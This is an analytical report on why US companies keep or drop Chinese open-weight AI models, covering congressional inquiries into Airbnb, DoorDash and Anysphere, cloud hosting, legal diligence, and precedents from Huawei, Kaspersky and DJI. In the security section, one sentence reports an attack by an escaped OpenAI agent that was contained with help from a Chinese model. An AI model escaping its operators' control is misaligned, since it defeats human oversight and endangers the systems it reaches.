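Companies' own accounts can show why they keep or drop a Chinese model, which usage totals can't, though companies may leave out embarrassing reasons. The best-documented cases are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, because two House committees asked all three for records. Only Anysphere is known to have cited something like regulatory risk as a reason to drop Chinese models, and it has not yet decided to drop them.

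### Three companies under investigation

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen because it was fast and cheap. The committees' chairmen cited that remark in an April 2026 letter to him, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026). Almost seven months later, the committees still described both models as running.

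DoorDash uses Chinese models more widely. On 6 July 2026 its co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that the company's AI code reviewer sent easier work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash's researchers reported that this pair beat the two older Claude models it replaced, at lower cost, on the company's own benchmark. Some of the improvement in quality may have come from Fable 5, so the result doesn't show how good Kimi was on its own.

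The committees wrote to DoorDash 25 days after Fang's post. The company told them that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take up to six months. In theory, a company that can switch this easily should keep the models until there is a rule against them, and DoorDash has said nothing publicly to suggest that it is doing otherwise. A spokesperson said the company would work with the committees on using both American frontier models and open-weight models safely.

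Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular coding tool. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model it had made by further training Kimi K2.5, but it didn't mention Kimi at the time. A developer intercepted a request to the model and found an identifier that included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Anysphere confirmed the connection within hours, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake.

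Anysphere had a strong commercial reason to use Kimi. It competes with OpenAI and Anthropic but also buys their models, which limits how far it can cut its own prices (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Anysphere's own benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and GPT-5.4 (63.9), and cost much less than either.

According to Constantin, the committees wrote in November that Anysphere planned to explore dropping Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". No general rule forbids Anysphere to build on Kimi, so this is the closest thing to direct support for Ball's claim from a named company. But a plan to explore is a weak commitment, and Anysphere was addressing committees that were investigating it for using these models. "Geopolitical risk" is also broader than regulatory risk. It could include the chance that Beijing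 will restrict foreign access to new models, which would be a reason to drop Chinese models regardless of US policy.

Anysphere also had a new alternative by then. In June, Cursor announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters that it was training from scratch with SpaceXAI instead of building on Kimi (Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026)). SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere in August. In the announcement, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of the partnership. Because its owner makes Grok, Anysphere has good reason to stop building on Kimi even if it sees no regulatory risk.

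However, the purchase probably increased the regulatory risk too. SpaceX has large contracts with the Pentagon and NASA, so it could lose much more from a rule on contractors than a coding startup could. The purchase reduced what Anysphere saves by using Kimi and increased what its owner might lose. Both changes give Anysphere more reason to stop using Kimi, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

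### What a letter from Congress costs

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China asked DoorDash on 31 July, by letter rather than subpoena, for seven categories of records within two weeks and a briefing a week later. The chairmen wanted a list of every Chinese model the company had tried since January 2025 and the results of its security tests, with an explanation for each kind of test it had skipped.

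Several of the requests concerned restrictions that had not been imposed. The chairmen asked for any assessment of possible sanctions or trade restrictions, and for any plan to replace the models if DoorDash lost access to them. They also asked whether the company had reconsidered Kimi after 22 July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and who had made that decision. But they conceded that the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, did not prohibit private companies from using Moonshot's models, and that copying alone would not show that a model contained malicious code.

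A company that expects such a letter has a reason to assess its regulatory risk in writing, even if it thinks the risk is small. But the cost of answering is unlikely to make many companies drop a model. The committees wrote to three companies in about seven months, or roughly five a year. If 1,000 companies are prominent enough to receive a letter, and a full answer costs $0.5m in lawyers' and engineers' time, each company has about a 0.5% chance of receiving one in a given year and an expected annual cost of about $2,500. Bad publicity could cost more, especially for a consumer brand.

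A company can also reduce the risk by keeping quiet. All three companies' use of Chinese models was public before the committees wrote to them. Chesky had given an interview, Fang had posted on X, and a developer had exposed Composer 2. Other companies may have learned to use Qwen without publicizing it. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees called their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Companies that talk openly about their models are probably less worried than most, so these cases may understate how cautious other companies are. They may equally understate how many companies use Chinese models.

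The investigation had not forced companies to drop Chinese models quickly. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen described their discussions with Anysphere and Airbnb as "productive". In the letter to DoorDash, they also acknowledged that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models, such as lower cost and less dependence on a few American suppliers.

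### Companies that ban the app and allow the model

Microsoft bans its employees from using DeepSeek's app but sells access to DeepSeek's models on its Azure cloud, where it added R1 in January 2025 after its own safety tests. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that May that the company had banned the app because data could go to China and Chinese propaganda could influence the answers. So the ban concerned the service in China more than the model's origin.

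Many other companies blocked the app in the same month. The security company Netskope told Bloomberg that 52% of its clients were blocking DeepSeek's site entirely, and a competitor, Armis, said hundreds of companies were doing so, particularly ones with government ties. They cited the risk that data might leak to the Chinese government. Netskope and Armis sell tools for controlling what employees use, so their clients are probably more cautious than the average business. Clients that block the site may also still run a downloaded model.

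The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that HSBC and Standard Chartered had begun testing DeepSeek's models internally. Strict supervision therefore doesn't automatically stop a bank from trying a Chinese model. But both banks do much of their business in Asia and answer mainly to British and Asian supervisors, so an American bank that fears Congress might decide differently. The tests also don't show that either bank would use the models to serve customers.

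The other large clouds made the same distinction between the service and the weights. Amazon began offering R1 as a fully managed service in March 2025, and Google added it later that year. Amazon tells customers that it does not share their prompts or the models' answers with the developers. This policy removes the main worry about the app. Amazon also offers GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List.

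Much as the theory predicts, Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells an AI assistant, moved some of its work from Anthropic to DeepSeek and used an American host to keep the data in the United States. It reported saving millions of dollars (TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026)). Worry about data determined which host Lindy chose but didn't stop it from adopting the model.

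### Which worries concern a future rule

Most of the reasons companies avoid Chinese models would remain even if Congress promised never to regulate the models. Security specialists interviewed for ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* mentioned China's data laws, political censorship, biased answers and uncertainty about the training data. Assaf Morag of the security company Flare saw the largest risks in data governance, the supply chain, compliance and daily operations rather than in the model weights. He thought companies should ask who operates the machines and whether anyone can audit the model, not just whether it is Chinese.

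The word "compliance" can mislead because a manager could use it both for obeying current law and for preparing for a law that might pass. A hospital that keeps patient records out of DeepSeek's app is obeying an existing privacy law. If it also refuses to run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines because Congress might ban them next year, it is responding to the chance of a new rule.

| Stated worry | Would it remain if new rules were impossible? | What might resolve it |
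|---|---|---|
| Data could reach China | Yes | An American host, or the company's own machines |
| Insecure code or biased answers | Yes | Testing, or a different model |
| Nobody to sue if the model fails | Yes | An indemnity from a host |
| Criticism from customers or the press | Mostly | Openness, or secrecy |
| Sanctions, a ban or a lost federal contract | Only where a rule already applies | A settled rule, or a replacement kept ready |

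Only the last of these is regulatory risk in Ball's sense. Criticism is a mixed case, because a hostile report from Congress can both frighten customers and make a rule more likely.

Security concerns can even favour a Chinese model. ITPro reports that Hugging Face used one to help contain an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, concluded that companies should keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, because the safeguards on closed models can stop defenders from investigating an attack. A company could use an American open model for this if it found one good enough.

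### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys often don't ask about these worries separately. Absolute Security, which sells security software, commissioned a survey of 250 British security chiefs in 2025. It reported that 81% wanted urgent government regulation of DeepSeek and that 34% had banned some AI tools because of cybersecurity concerns. Most respondents wanted regulation, so the survey is poor evidence that fear of regulation drives companies away. It also asked about one famous developer, and a security chief who distrusts DeepSeek's app may not object to running Qwen on a British server.

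The Menlo Ventures survey of American decision-makers in September 2026 measured use rather than attitudes. It found that Chinese models take most of the spending on open models, which makes a general retreat unlikely but doesn't show how many other buyers stayed away or why. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so readers might expect it to favour closed models, which makes its finding about Chinese models more credible.

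A better survey would describe one realistic use, such as summarising documents with Kimi K3 on an American host, and change one condition at a time. Suppose 80 of 200 buyers would refuse. The researcher could ask those 80 whether they would accept if Congress guaranteed no new restrictions for five years. If 20 changed their minds, regulatory risk would explain refusal by 10% of all buyers, not the full 40% who refused. Asking the other 60 whether they would accept the identical model from an American developer would show how much of the remaining distrust concerns China.

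Even this survey would record only what people expect to do. A manager who says the company would never use a Chinese model might decide differently after seeing the price difference in next year's budget. Managers may also be wrong about what their company uses now. A bank's technology chief could truthfully report having approved no Chinese models while the bank's staff use Composer 2 every day. Surveys should therefore ask companies how they know what their suppliers use, and count "don't know" as a separate answer.

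### How lawyers turn uncertainty into routine

In August 2026 the American law firm Cooley published *Unlocking the Weights*, which advises companies that want to run open-weight models to treat foreign origin as part of "standard diligence" and not as "a bar to adoption". Before using a model, Cooley says, a company should find out who owns the developer, where it trained the model, and whether the Entity List or other trade restrictions apply. If the work involves sensitive or government data, the company should consider a further national security review.

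Cooley also recommends a contingency plan in case the licence, the model's availability or the law changes. Such a plan makes it easier to stop using the model later, so this kind of legal advice works against Ball's mechanism. A vague threat might have scared a company off, but the advice replaces it with a list of tasks, and the company can go ahead once it has done them.

The tasks cost money, however. Suppose the review costs $50,000 for each model. A department that would save $1m a year by using a Chinese model will readily pay for the review, but one that would save $30,000 will probably use the American model the company has already approved. Diligence should therefore deter many small projects from using Chinese models, but few large ones. Some of the cost is not specific to Chinese models. Cooley recommends the same licence and security checks for every open-weight model, and warns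 that a company running one itself may have no indemnity from anyone.

ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, drew more defensive advice from the committees' letters. It recommends that companies keep a current inventory of their models, along with the test results and approvals that explain each choice. If a company decides not to test a model, it should record why, because the committees asked for reasons. Employees' messages about the choice may also become evidence. A cautious lawyer might add that avoiding Chinese models entirely is the easiest choice to defend, although neither Cooley nor ComplexDiscovery gives that advice.

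Both advise checking where a supplier's model came from. ComplexDiscovery suggests asking each vendor for the name, version and developer of the base model inside its product. The wording of the question matters. Anysphere said about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from Kimi, so a salesperson who was asked "Is this model Chinese?" might sincerely have answered that it was Anysphere's own. "Which model did you start from?" is harder to misunderstand. But the answer depends on the vendor's records, and a vendor that bought its model from another startup may not know.

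A customer can go further and write the answer into the contract. The supplier might promise that no model in its product descends from one trained by a Chinese developer, and agree to give notice before changing the model. This makes hiding the model riskier for the supplier. In the earlier example, a supplier that hid a Chinese derivative from a $10m customer had a financial reason to switch once the yearly chance of discovery exceeded 10%. If it would also have to pay $10m in damages for a false promise, that threshold falls to 5%.

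Such promises could also make startups more cautious, though Ball expected them to keep using Chinese models. A startup has no supervisor, but it may have a bank as a customer. If the bank's standard contract excludes Chinese models, the startup could lose the bank's business by using them. Like the vendor with one federal customer, it might then find it cheaper to use American models for everyone. The large companies that write such contracts could therefore affect startups' choice of models more than the government's own power over startups does.

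Insurance could work in a similar way. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These apply to American and Chinese models alike, so they give a company no reason to prefer either. An insurer would give companies a reason to avoid Chinese models if it charged more to cover their use, or asked about them on the application form, since a wrong answer could put the cover at risk. A company that didn't know whether its products contained a Chinese model would then have to find out before signing.

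### Forecasts about the DeepSeek order

Four days after Homeland Security published its order against DeepSeek, The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported experts' forecasts that the effect might reach beyond government agencies and influence which models software companies, cloud providers and other businesses chose. Ball's claim depends on this spillover, but it was only a prediction, and four days is too short for most companies to review a model, let alone replace one.

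The forecast is most plausible for software companies that sell the same product to government agencies and private customers. It is less convincing for cloud providers, which can exclude DeepSeek from their government services and keep selling it to other customers. Microsoft similarly bans its employees from using the DeepSeek app but sells the model.

By contrast, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reported experts' view that restrictions could raise AI costs and hurt innovation but would fail to curb Chinese models' global reach. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Both forecasts could be right, because American companies could become more cautious while use grew elsewhere.

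Mark Montgomery, a security expert, told Smalley that companies would always put a lower initial cost ahead of safety. That is also a forecast, and it counts against Ball's approach, although Montgomery supports stronger action against Chinese technology. If companies ignore a danger to their own systems to save money, they may also ignore a vague threat from Washington, unless it could lose them a contract or bring a fine.

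Supplier questionnaires could provide an early test of these forecasts. A contractor whose only federal customers are civilian agencies may now ask its suppliers about DeepSeek. If it adds Kimi and Qwen to its 2027 questionnaire and rejects products that contain them, it is being more cautious than the order requires.

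## Earlier restrictions on Huawei, Kaspersky and DJI

The forecast that the DeepSeek order will influence companies it doesn't bind can be compared with what happened when Washington restricted other foreign technology. The best-known cases are Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecoms equipment; Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software; and DJI, a Chinese maker of drones. In each case officials first gave a warning, then imposed a limited rule, and years later brought in something close to a ban:

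| | Huawei and ZTE | Kaspersky | DJI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | House intelligence committee, October 2012 | FBI briefings to companies, early 2017 | US Army tells its units to stop using DJI, August 2017 |
| Private buyers' response | Large carriers stayed away; rural carriers kept buying | Some energy companies left; Best Buy stopped selling it | No visible retreat |
| Limited rule | 2018 law on federal purchases and contractors' own use | Directive to civilian agencies, September 2017 | Entity List, December 2020, then limits on government buyers |
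| Private buyers' response | Rural carriers later asked for money to replace the equipment | North American bookings fell 8% in 2017 and 25% in 2018 | DJI still made over 96% of the drones detected in a 2025 study |
| Broad ban | No approval of new equipment, November 2022 | Sales and updates, June 2024 | No approval of new models, December 2025 |
| Result | 53 of 126 small-carrier removal projects finished by June 2026 | The company had to leave the US market | Existing models remain on sale |

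Even the broad bans let most private users keep the products they already had. The main exception was carriers receiving certain federal subsidies, which had to remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

### Large carriers and small ones

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that China could use Huawei and ZTE equipment to spy on American networks or disrupt them, and urged carriers to buy from other companies. The warning had no legal force, but the largest carriers needed little persuading. In 2010 Sprint had left both companies out of a major network upgrade, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary phoned its chief executive. In 2013, when the Japanese company SoftBank wanted to buy Sprint, SoftBank and Sprint assured the government that they would keep Huawei out of Sprint's network and replace the Huawei equipment at Clearwire, a carrier Sprint was taking over. In January 2018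 AT&T dropped a plan to sell a Huawei phone, a few weeks after members of Congress raised concerns with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

No law forbade any of these deals, so this is probably the best historical support for Ball's claim. Large carriers sell services to federal agencies and need official approval for mergers and radio licences, so officials could hurt them in many ways without a rule about Huawei. They also had less to gain from Huawei than small carriers did, because they could afford equipment from Ericsson or Nokia.

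The pressure was much more direct than the kind Ball described, though. A bank that reads about possible sanctions on Moonshot has to guess what the government wants, unlike a chief executive who gets a call from a cabinet secretary about a particular contract. Apart from Clearwire, the pressure mostly stopped large carriers from adopting Huawei equipment, and getting them to remove equipment they had already installed might have been much harder.

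Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. They had few mergers for officials to block and little federal business to lose. They depended on federal subsidies for rural service, but they faced no serious restriction for seven years, until the FCC voted in November 2019 to stop them from spending those subsidies on Huawei and ZTE.

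The overall pattern is close to Ball's prediction, if large carriers stand in for regulated enterprises and rural carriers for startups. Size doesn't explain everything, though. Level 3, a large operator of long-distance networks, also needed federal money to remove equipment.

### Section 889

Congress went much further in August 2018 with Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which covers Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. Since August 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying products that rely on these companies' equipment as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from signing contracts with any company that itself uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. The law makes some exceptions, including one for equipment that can't redirect or read the data passing through it.

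No current purchasing rule on Chinese AI models is as broad as Section 889. The DeepSeek order doesn't cover most of a contractor's internal use. Under a rule like Section 889, the contractor could lose all its federal contracts for the same use. Suppose a company earns $50m a year from federal contracts and could save $1m a year by using Kimi to answer retail customers. The savings would justify at most a 2% chance each year of losing the contracts, even if switching models cost nothing.

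That calculation assumes the company can't switch in time. Congress gave contractors two years before the restriction on their own use took effect, which should have made even this severe rule a weak threat. In practice the notice was less helpful, because the government published its instructions for complying with that restriction only a month before it took effect.

Section 889 binds the company that signs the federal contract. That company doesn't have to extend the restriction on internal use to its subcontractors, but it does have to consider the products and services it uses itself. A similar rule for AI models could cover a customer service tool that contained a renamed derivative of Qwen, even if the contractor had never heard of Qwen.

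Huawei's sales are a poor measure of what Section 889 achieved. The large carriers had bought little Huawei network equipment, and the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, before either stage of the law took effect. A contractor that removed a Huawei router because of Section 889 was complying with a condition of its contract, so its decision wouldn't count as spillover.

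### Paying to remove the equipment

In 2020 Congress created a programme to pay carriers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost at $4.98bn. Congress initially provided $1.9bn and did not authorise the FCC to borrow the other $3.08bn until December 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

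Most of the completed projects finished after the extra money arrived. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had certified only 13 of the 126 small-carrier projects as complete by December 2025. By June 2026, a month after the main deadline, they had certified 53. The FCC had approved about $1.5bn in claims by the end of May, roughly 30% of the estimated total cost, and had given most of the unfinished projects more time. Level 3 has until May 2027.

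In their latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% reported labour shortages, 15% reported problems with weather, and 11% had trouble with permits or access to sites. Few of these problems would delay a company replacing an AI model, though a bank, for example, would still have to test the new model and get it approved.

The payments also created a perverse incentive. Suppose a rural carrier could save $2m a year with Huawei equipment that would cost $20m to replace. If it had to pay for the replacement itself, it should have avoided Huawei once the yearly chance of a rule requiring replacement exceeded 10%. If it expected the government to pay, it could have bought from Huawei whatever the risk. Carriers couldn't have counted on the payments in 2012, but they might reasonably have guessed that Congress wouldn't let rural phone service collapse.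 Companies that use Qwen have much less reason to expect such help, because most models are cheap to replace and few towns would lose an essential service without them. For that reason, regulatory risk should deter these companies more.

### Kaspersky and the 2017 directive

Kaspersky is a better test of spillover, because the first rule bound only civilian agencies and the company reported its sales afterwards.

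Pressure on companies to drop Kaspersky began before any rule required it. CyberScoop's *FBI pushes private sector to cut ties with Kaspersky* reports that from early 2017 the FBI briefed energy companies and other users of industrial control systems on Kaspersky's alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Several quietly moved towards its competitors, while the big technology companies were less cooperative. This looks like Ball's pattern, since energy companies are closely supervised, but they may have been protecting themselves rather than anticipating a rule. The FBI was telling them that their own systems were in danger, soon after cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid.

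In July the government removed Kaspersky from its lists of approved suppliers. On 8 September Best Buy, the largest American electronics retailer, stopped selling the software because it felt there were "too many unanswered questions", according to Fortune's *Best Buy Drops This Popular Antivirus Software Because of Russia Hacking Fears* (2017). Five days later the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its directive, which gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. Office Depot dropped the software that month. In October Staples removed it from more than 1,200 stores, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

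Federal agencies bought very little from Kaspersky. Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2017), which began its lawsuit against the directive, values their active licences at less than $54,000, or 0.03% of the company's annual US sales. Nextgov's *Kaspersky Seeks Immediate Halt to Federal Government Ban* (2018) reports that 15% of agencies found the products, often in small offices that the central IT department didn't control. Any large fall in Kaspersky's US sales therefore had to come from buyers outside the federal government, and the directive bound none of these except some contractors working on federal systems.

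The falls were large:

| Kaspersky's sales | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| US retail, third quarter of 2017 | −37% |
| US retail, fourth quarter of 2017 | −61% |
| US businesses, third quarter of 2017 | −33% |
| US businesses, fourth quarter of 2017 | −45% |
| All of North America, 2017 | −8% |
| All of North America, 2018 | −25% |

The quarterly figures come from Kaspersky Lab's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), in which the company tried to convince a judge that the directive had badly hurt it. Two days later, in a press release meant to reassure customers, Kaspersky Lab (2018) announced a much smaller fall of 8% for North America. Both can be true, since the first half of 2017 may have been strong, and the retail and business figures may leave out software that people bought online directly from the company. The annual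 figures are the safer guide because they cover every kind of sale.

The two annual falls left North American bookings about 31% below their 2016 level. European bookings rose by about 4% over the same two years, according to the company's figures for 2017 and Kaspersky Lab (2019). Europe is an imperfect comparison, since some governments there also had doubts about Kaspersky, but a weaker product or a worldwide slump can't easily explain a gap of 35 percentage points. If North American sales were about $180m in 2016, as the company's US figures roughly imply, annual sales there had fallen by more than $50m by 2018, about a thousand times what federal agencies were paying.

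### Whether regulatory risk caused the fall

Some of the decline came before the directive, which DHS issued on 13 September, with 18 of the quarter's 92 days left. If Kaspersky's retail sales had been spread evenly over the quarter and had then stopped, the quarter's total would have fallen by about 20%, but it fell by 37%. Earlier events, such as the removal from the approved lists, press reports and Best Buy's decision, therefore probably accounted for at least close to half of the fall.

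DHS seems to have welcomed the wider effect. Asked in October 2017 how the government should inform consumers about the risk, a senior official called the directive a "fairly strong signal". According to Kaspersky's court filing, many customers who returned the software mentioned the directive, and some business buyers said they still considered Kaspersky the best technical choice but were unwilling or unable to buy it because of DHS's actions. This is close to what Ball described. However, Kaspersky was suing the government when it gave this account, and some of those buyers may have had federal contracts.

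Ordinary shoppers are more likely to have dropped Kaspersky for fear of spying than for fear of the law. They faced no penalty for using the software, and they could easily replace it for about the same price. Antivirus software also has deep access to a computer, so an official accusation that it might help spies undermines the reason for buying it. A model that summarises insurance claims on an American server does not depend on trust in the same way. The Kaspersky case is strong evidence that a narrow federal rule can lead private buyers to switch, but much weaker evidence that they switched because of regulatory risk.

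The retailers also made the choice for many customers. Staples shoppers in November 2017 couldn't buy Kaspersky, whatever they thought of the allegations, and some stores encouraged existing users to switch to a competitor. Kaspersky did better where customers could still buy from it directly. Its sales of new digital licences in North America rose by 8% in 2018, even as total bookings fell by a quarter. Large hosts of AI models are in the retailers' position, while developers who download weights are more like the customers who bought online.

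Venable (2018) reports that a federal court rejected Kaspersky's challenge in May 2018. Congress had already passed a law banning federal use of the company's product, and the court reasoned that no agency would buy it in the months before the ban took effect.

### A warning in Germany, and the American sales ban

Germany later warned against Kaspersky without banning it. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its information security agency, the BSI, advised people to replace the company's antivirus software. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) wrote that the software probably had around 10% of the market and that no rule specified how companies should handle the warning. An IT manager who ignored the warning would have had to justify that decision after a break-in, even though the BSI had offered no proof of a specific threat.

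The warning was still in force in 2026, and German judges had refused to suspend it. heise online's *Kaspersky* reports that the company claims to have lost at least a hundred million because of the warning. If that is accurate, a warning alone can do great damage. But the company had a reason to overstate the loss, since it was lobbying to have the warning withdrawn, and many Germans would have avoided Russian software after the invasion anyway. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026), the company threatened to sue the BSI, so it evidently thought the warning still mattered four years later.

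Kaspersky kept some U.S. customers for almost seven years after the directive. On 20 June 2024, the Commerce Department banned it from selling cybersecurity products to Americans (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). The ban relied on a 2019 executive order on foreign technology in supply chains, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). The department's 2025 draft rules on Chinese open models would also have relied on its supply-chain powers.

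Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024) notes that Kaspersky could update existing customers' software only until 29 September. That deadline mattered more than any penalty on users would have, because antivirus software that can't recognise new viruses soon becomes nearly useless. The government could therefore end its use by giving orders only to the supplier.

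### DJI

Listings and official suspicion were not enough to drive DJI out of much of its American market. After the Army's order in 2017, the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, and Florida stopped public safety agencies from using its drones in 2023, according to Robotics Press' *DJI's Entity List Designation Splits the Global Drone Market*. The Pentagon named DJI a Chinese military company in 2022, and a law passed in December 2023 barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones.

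Yet DroneXL (2026), a trade site that opposes the restrictions, reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in a study funded by the Federal Aviation Administration. Skydio, DJI's best-known American competitor, made slightly more than 1%. Researchers collected the data up to November 2025, using sensors at 64 locations to pick up the identification signals that most drones must broadcast. The sensors miss drones that don't broadcast, and the figures cover all drones in use, including old ones. Estimates of DJI's share of sales are lower, at 76% to 90%.

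However, old drones can't explain the result, because four DJI models released in 2023 or later made up 47% of all drones detected. Their owners must have bought them after the Entity List designation and the Pentagon's listing.

Those listings posed no risk to most buyers. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to DJI, so buying one of its drones broke no rule. Most of the popular models weigh three pounds or less and suit hobbyists and small businesses, who have no government contracts to lose. These buyers also had no good alternative, since American drones often cost several times as much and Skydio stopped selling consumer models in 2023. DJI's drones broadcast their identity, which made them easy to detect, but that deterred nobody while using them was legal.

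Even public agencies often waited until a rule affected them. DroneXL describes a survey of 25 state transportation departments that found 467 drones grounded or under restrictions. Wisconsin had lost its whole fleet, and Colorado had lost 90% of its fleet. These departments had apparently kept drones that federal officials had warned about for years, probably because replacing them would have been expensive.

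The broad restriction came on 22 December 2025, when the FCC added new models of foreign-made drones to its list of equipment it won't approve (FCC (2025)). UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, explains that shops may still sell models the FCC had already approved, including DJI's, and that owners may keep flying them. The 96% figure comes from just before the restriction, and DJI's share will probably fall slowly as the approved models age.

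Congress had announced the risk a year earlier in the 2025 defence act, which provided for restrictions on DJI and Autel, another Chinese maker, unless a security agency cleared them within a year. According to DroneXL, nobody carried out the review. Buyers could secure the right to use a drone by buying it before the decision date, which gave them a reason to buy early, although in theory a known decision date should make buyers wait.

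According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FCC's action was also much broader than people had expected, because it covered nearly all foreign-made drones and critical parts. The Pentagon or DHS can exempt a drone it considers safe, according to the legal alert *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025). But a buyer who had switched from DJI to a European brand to avoid regulatory risk could still lose access to that brand's next model. Similarly, a company that replaces Qwen with a French model might wonder whether a future rule would treat all foreign models alike.

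### What differed between the cases

Four differences probably explain much of the variation:

| | Huawei and ZTE | Kaspersky | DJI | Chinese AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price advantage | Large for rural carriers | Small | Large | From about 10% for K3 against GPT-5.6 Sol to over 80% on average open and closed prices |
| Substitutes | Good but expensive | Many, at similar prices | Few for small buyers | Many closed models, fewer open ones |
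| Ease of detection | Easy to inspect | Easy to find by scanning computers | Easy, by radio signal | Easy at a host, hard in a renamed derivative |
| Buyers' dependence on government | High for large carriers | Low for most buyers | Low for most buyers | High for contractors, low for most startups |

The three cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. Kaspersky, for example, had closer substitutes than DJI, but officials also made a more alarming accusation against it. Comparing buyers of the same product is more informative. Large and small carriers received the same warning about the same equipment, and those that depended more on the government and could better afford a substitute avoided it.

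The Kaspersky case suggests that a warning can drive away even buyers who don't depend on the government. Shoppers with no federal contracts left in large numbers, probably because switching cost them almost nothing. DJI's customers had equally little to fear from the government, but they would have had to pay much more for another drone or do without one. All three cases roughly fit the pattern that unregulated buyers leave after a warning if a good substitute costs about the same, and otherwise wait for a binding rule.

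These cases suggest that the effect of regulatory risk on model choice will depend heavily on what a company needs. A company that could use Grok 4.5 for the same job as K3 is in much the same position as a Kaspersky customer, and even a mild warning might be enough to make it switch. A startup that needs open weights at the lowest price is more like a DJI pilot. A bank may resemble a large carrier, but only if its supervisor applies similar pressure.

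### Radios, antivirus software and model weights

The comparison breaks down in several places, some of which make regulatory risk more effective against models and some less.

The biggest weakness of the comparison with these earlier restrictions is that downloaded weights don't need their developer. Cell tower radios need spare parts and software fixes, drones need batteries, and antivirus software needs constant updates, so the government could put pressure on users through the supplier. If it banned all dealings with Moonshot, a bank's downloaded copy of the company's K3 model would still produce the same answers. The bank therefore has less to fear from such a ban than Kaspersky's customers did in 2024.

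A company already using K3 could still lose access to better versions. Moonshot put a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, on the market within about three months of releasing K3's weights. A software company that competes on the quality of its coding assistant would soon notice if it had to keep using the older one, while a company that only summarises support calls might be content with the same model for years. A ban on new releases would therefore put far more pressure on some users than on others.

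Renaming also makes models harder to control. Someone can identify a Huawei radio by looking at it, and a DJI drone broadcasts its identity. But a startup can retrain Qwen and sell the result under a new name, as Anysphere did with Kimi. Kaspersky posed the same problem to some extent, because other companies built its technology into their own products. The 2017 directive covered Kaspersky-branded products, whereas the DeepSeek order also covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology. The wider wording should catch more derivatives, but only if somebody knows which model they came from.

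Companies and agencies can replace software much faster than network equipment. DHS said in December 2017 that agencies had mostly finished removing Kaspersky, three months after the directive. DoorDash expects replacing its Chinese models to take between almost no time and six months, while rural carriers are still replacing radios eight years after Section 889 became law. Vague threats have less effect when companies can switch quickly, because they can wait for an actual rule. But such a rule would also work faster, and officials could impose it without finding $5bn to pay for replacements. That may make a rule more likely than it was for Huawei, which would partly offset companies' greater freedom to wait.

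Hosts could give the government its strongest advantage. If the main American hosts dropped K3, many customers would lose convenient access to it, as shoppers did when three retail chains dropped Kaspersky. No rule required the chains to act, but they all did so within about five weeks of one another. So far the large cloud providers have not followed that pattern, and Amazon began selling GLM-5.3 after the government had accused its developer of copying American models. One reason may be that the accusation concerned harm to American developers, whereas customers of Best Buy, one of the three chains, were hearing that Kaspersky might be a danger to them.

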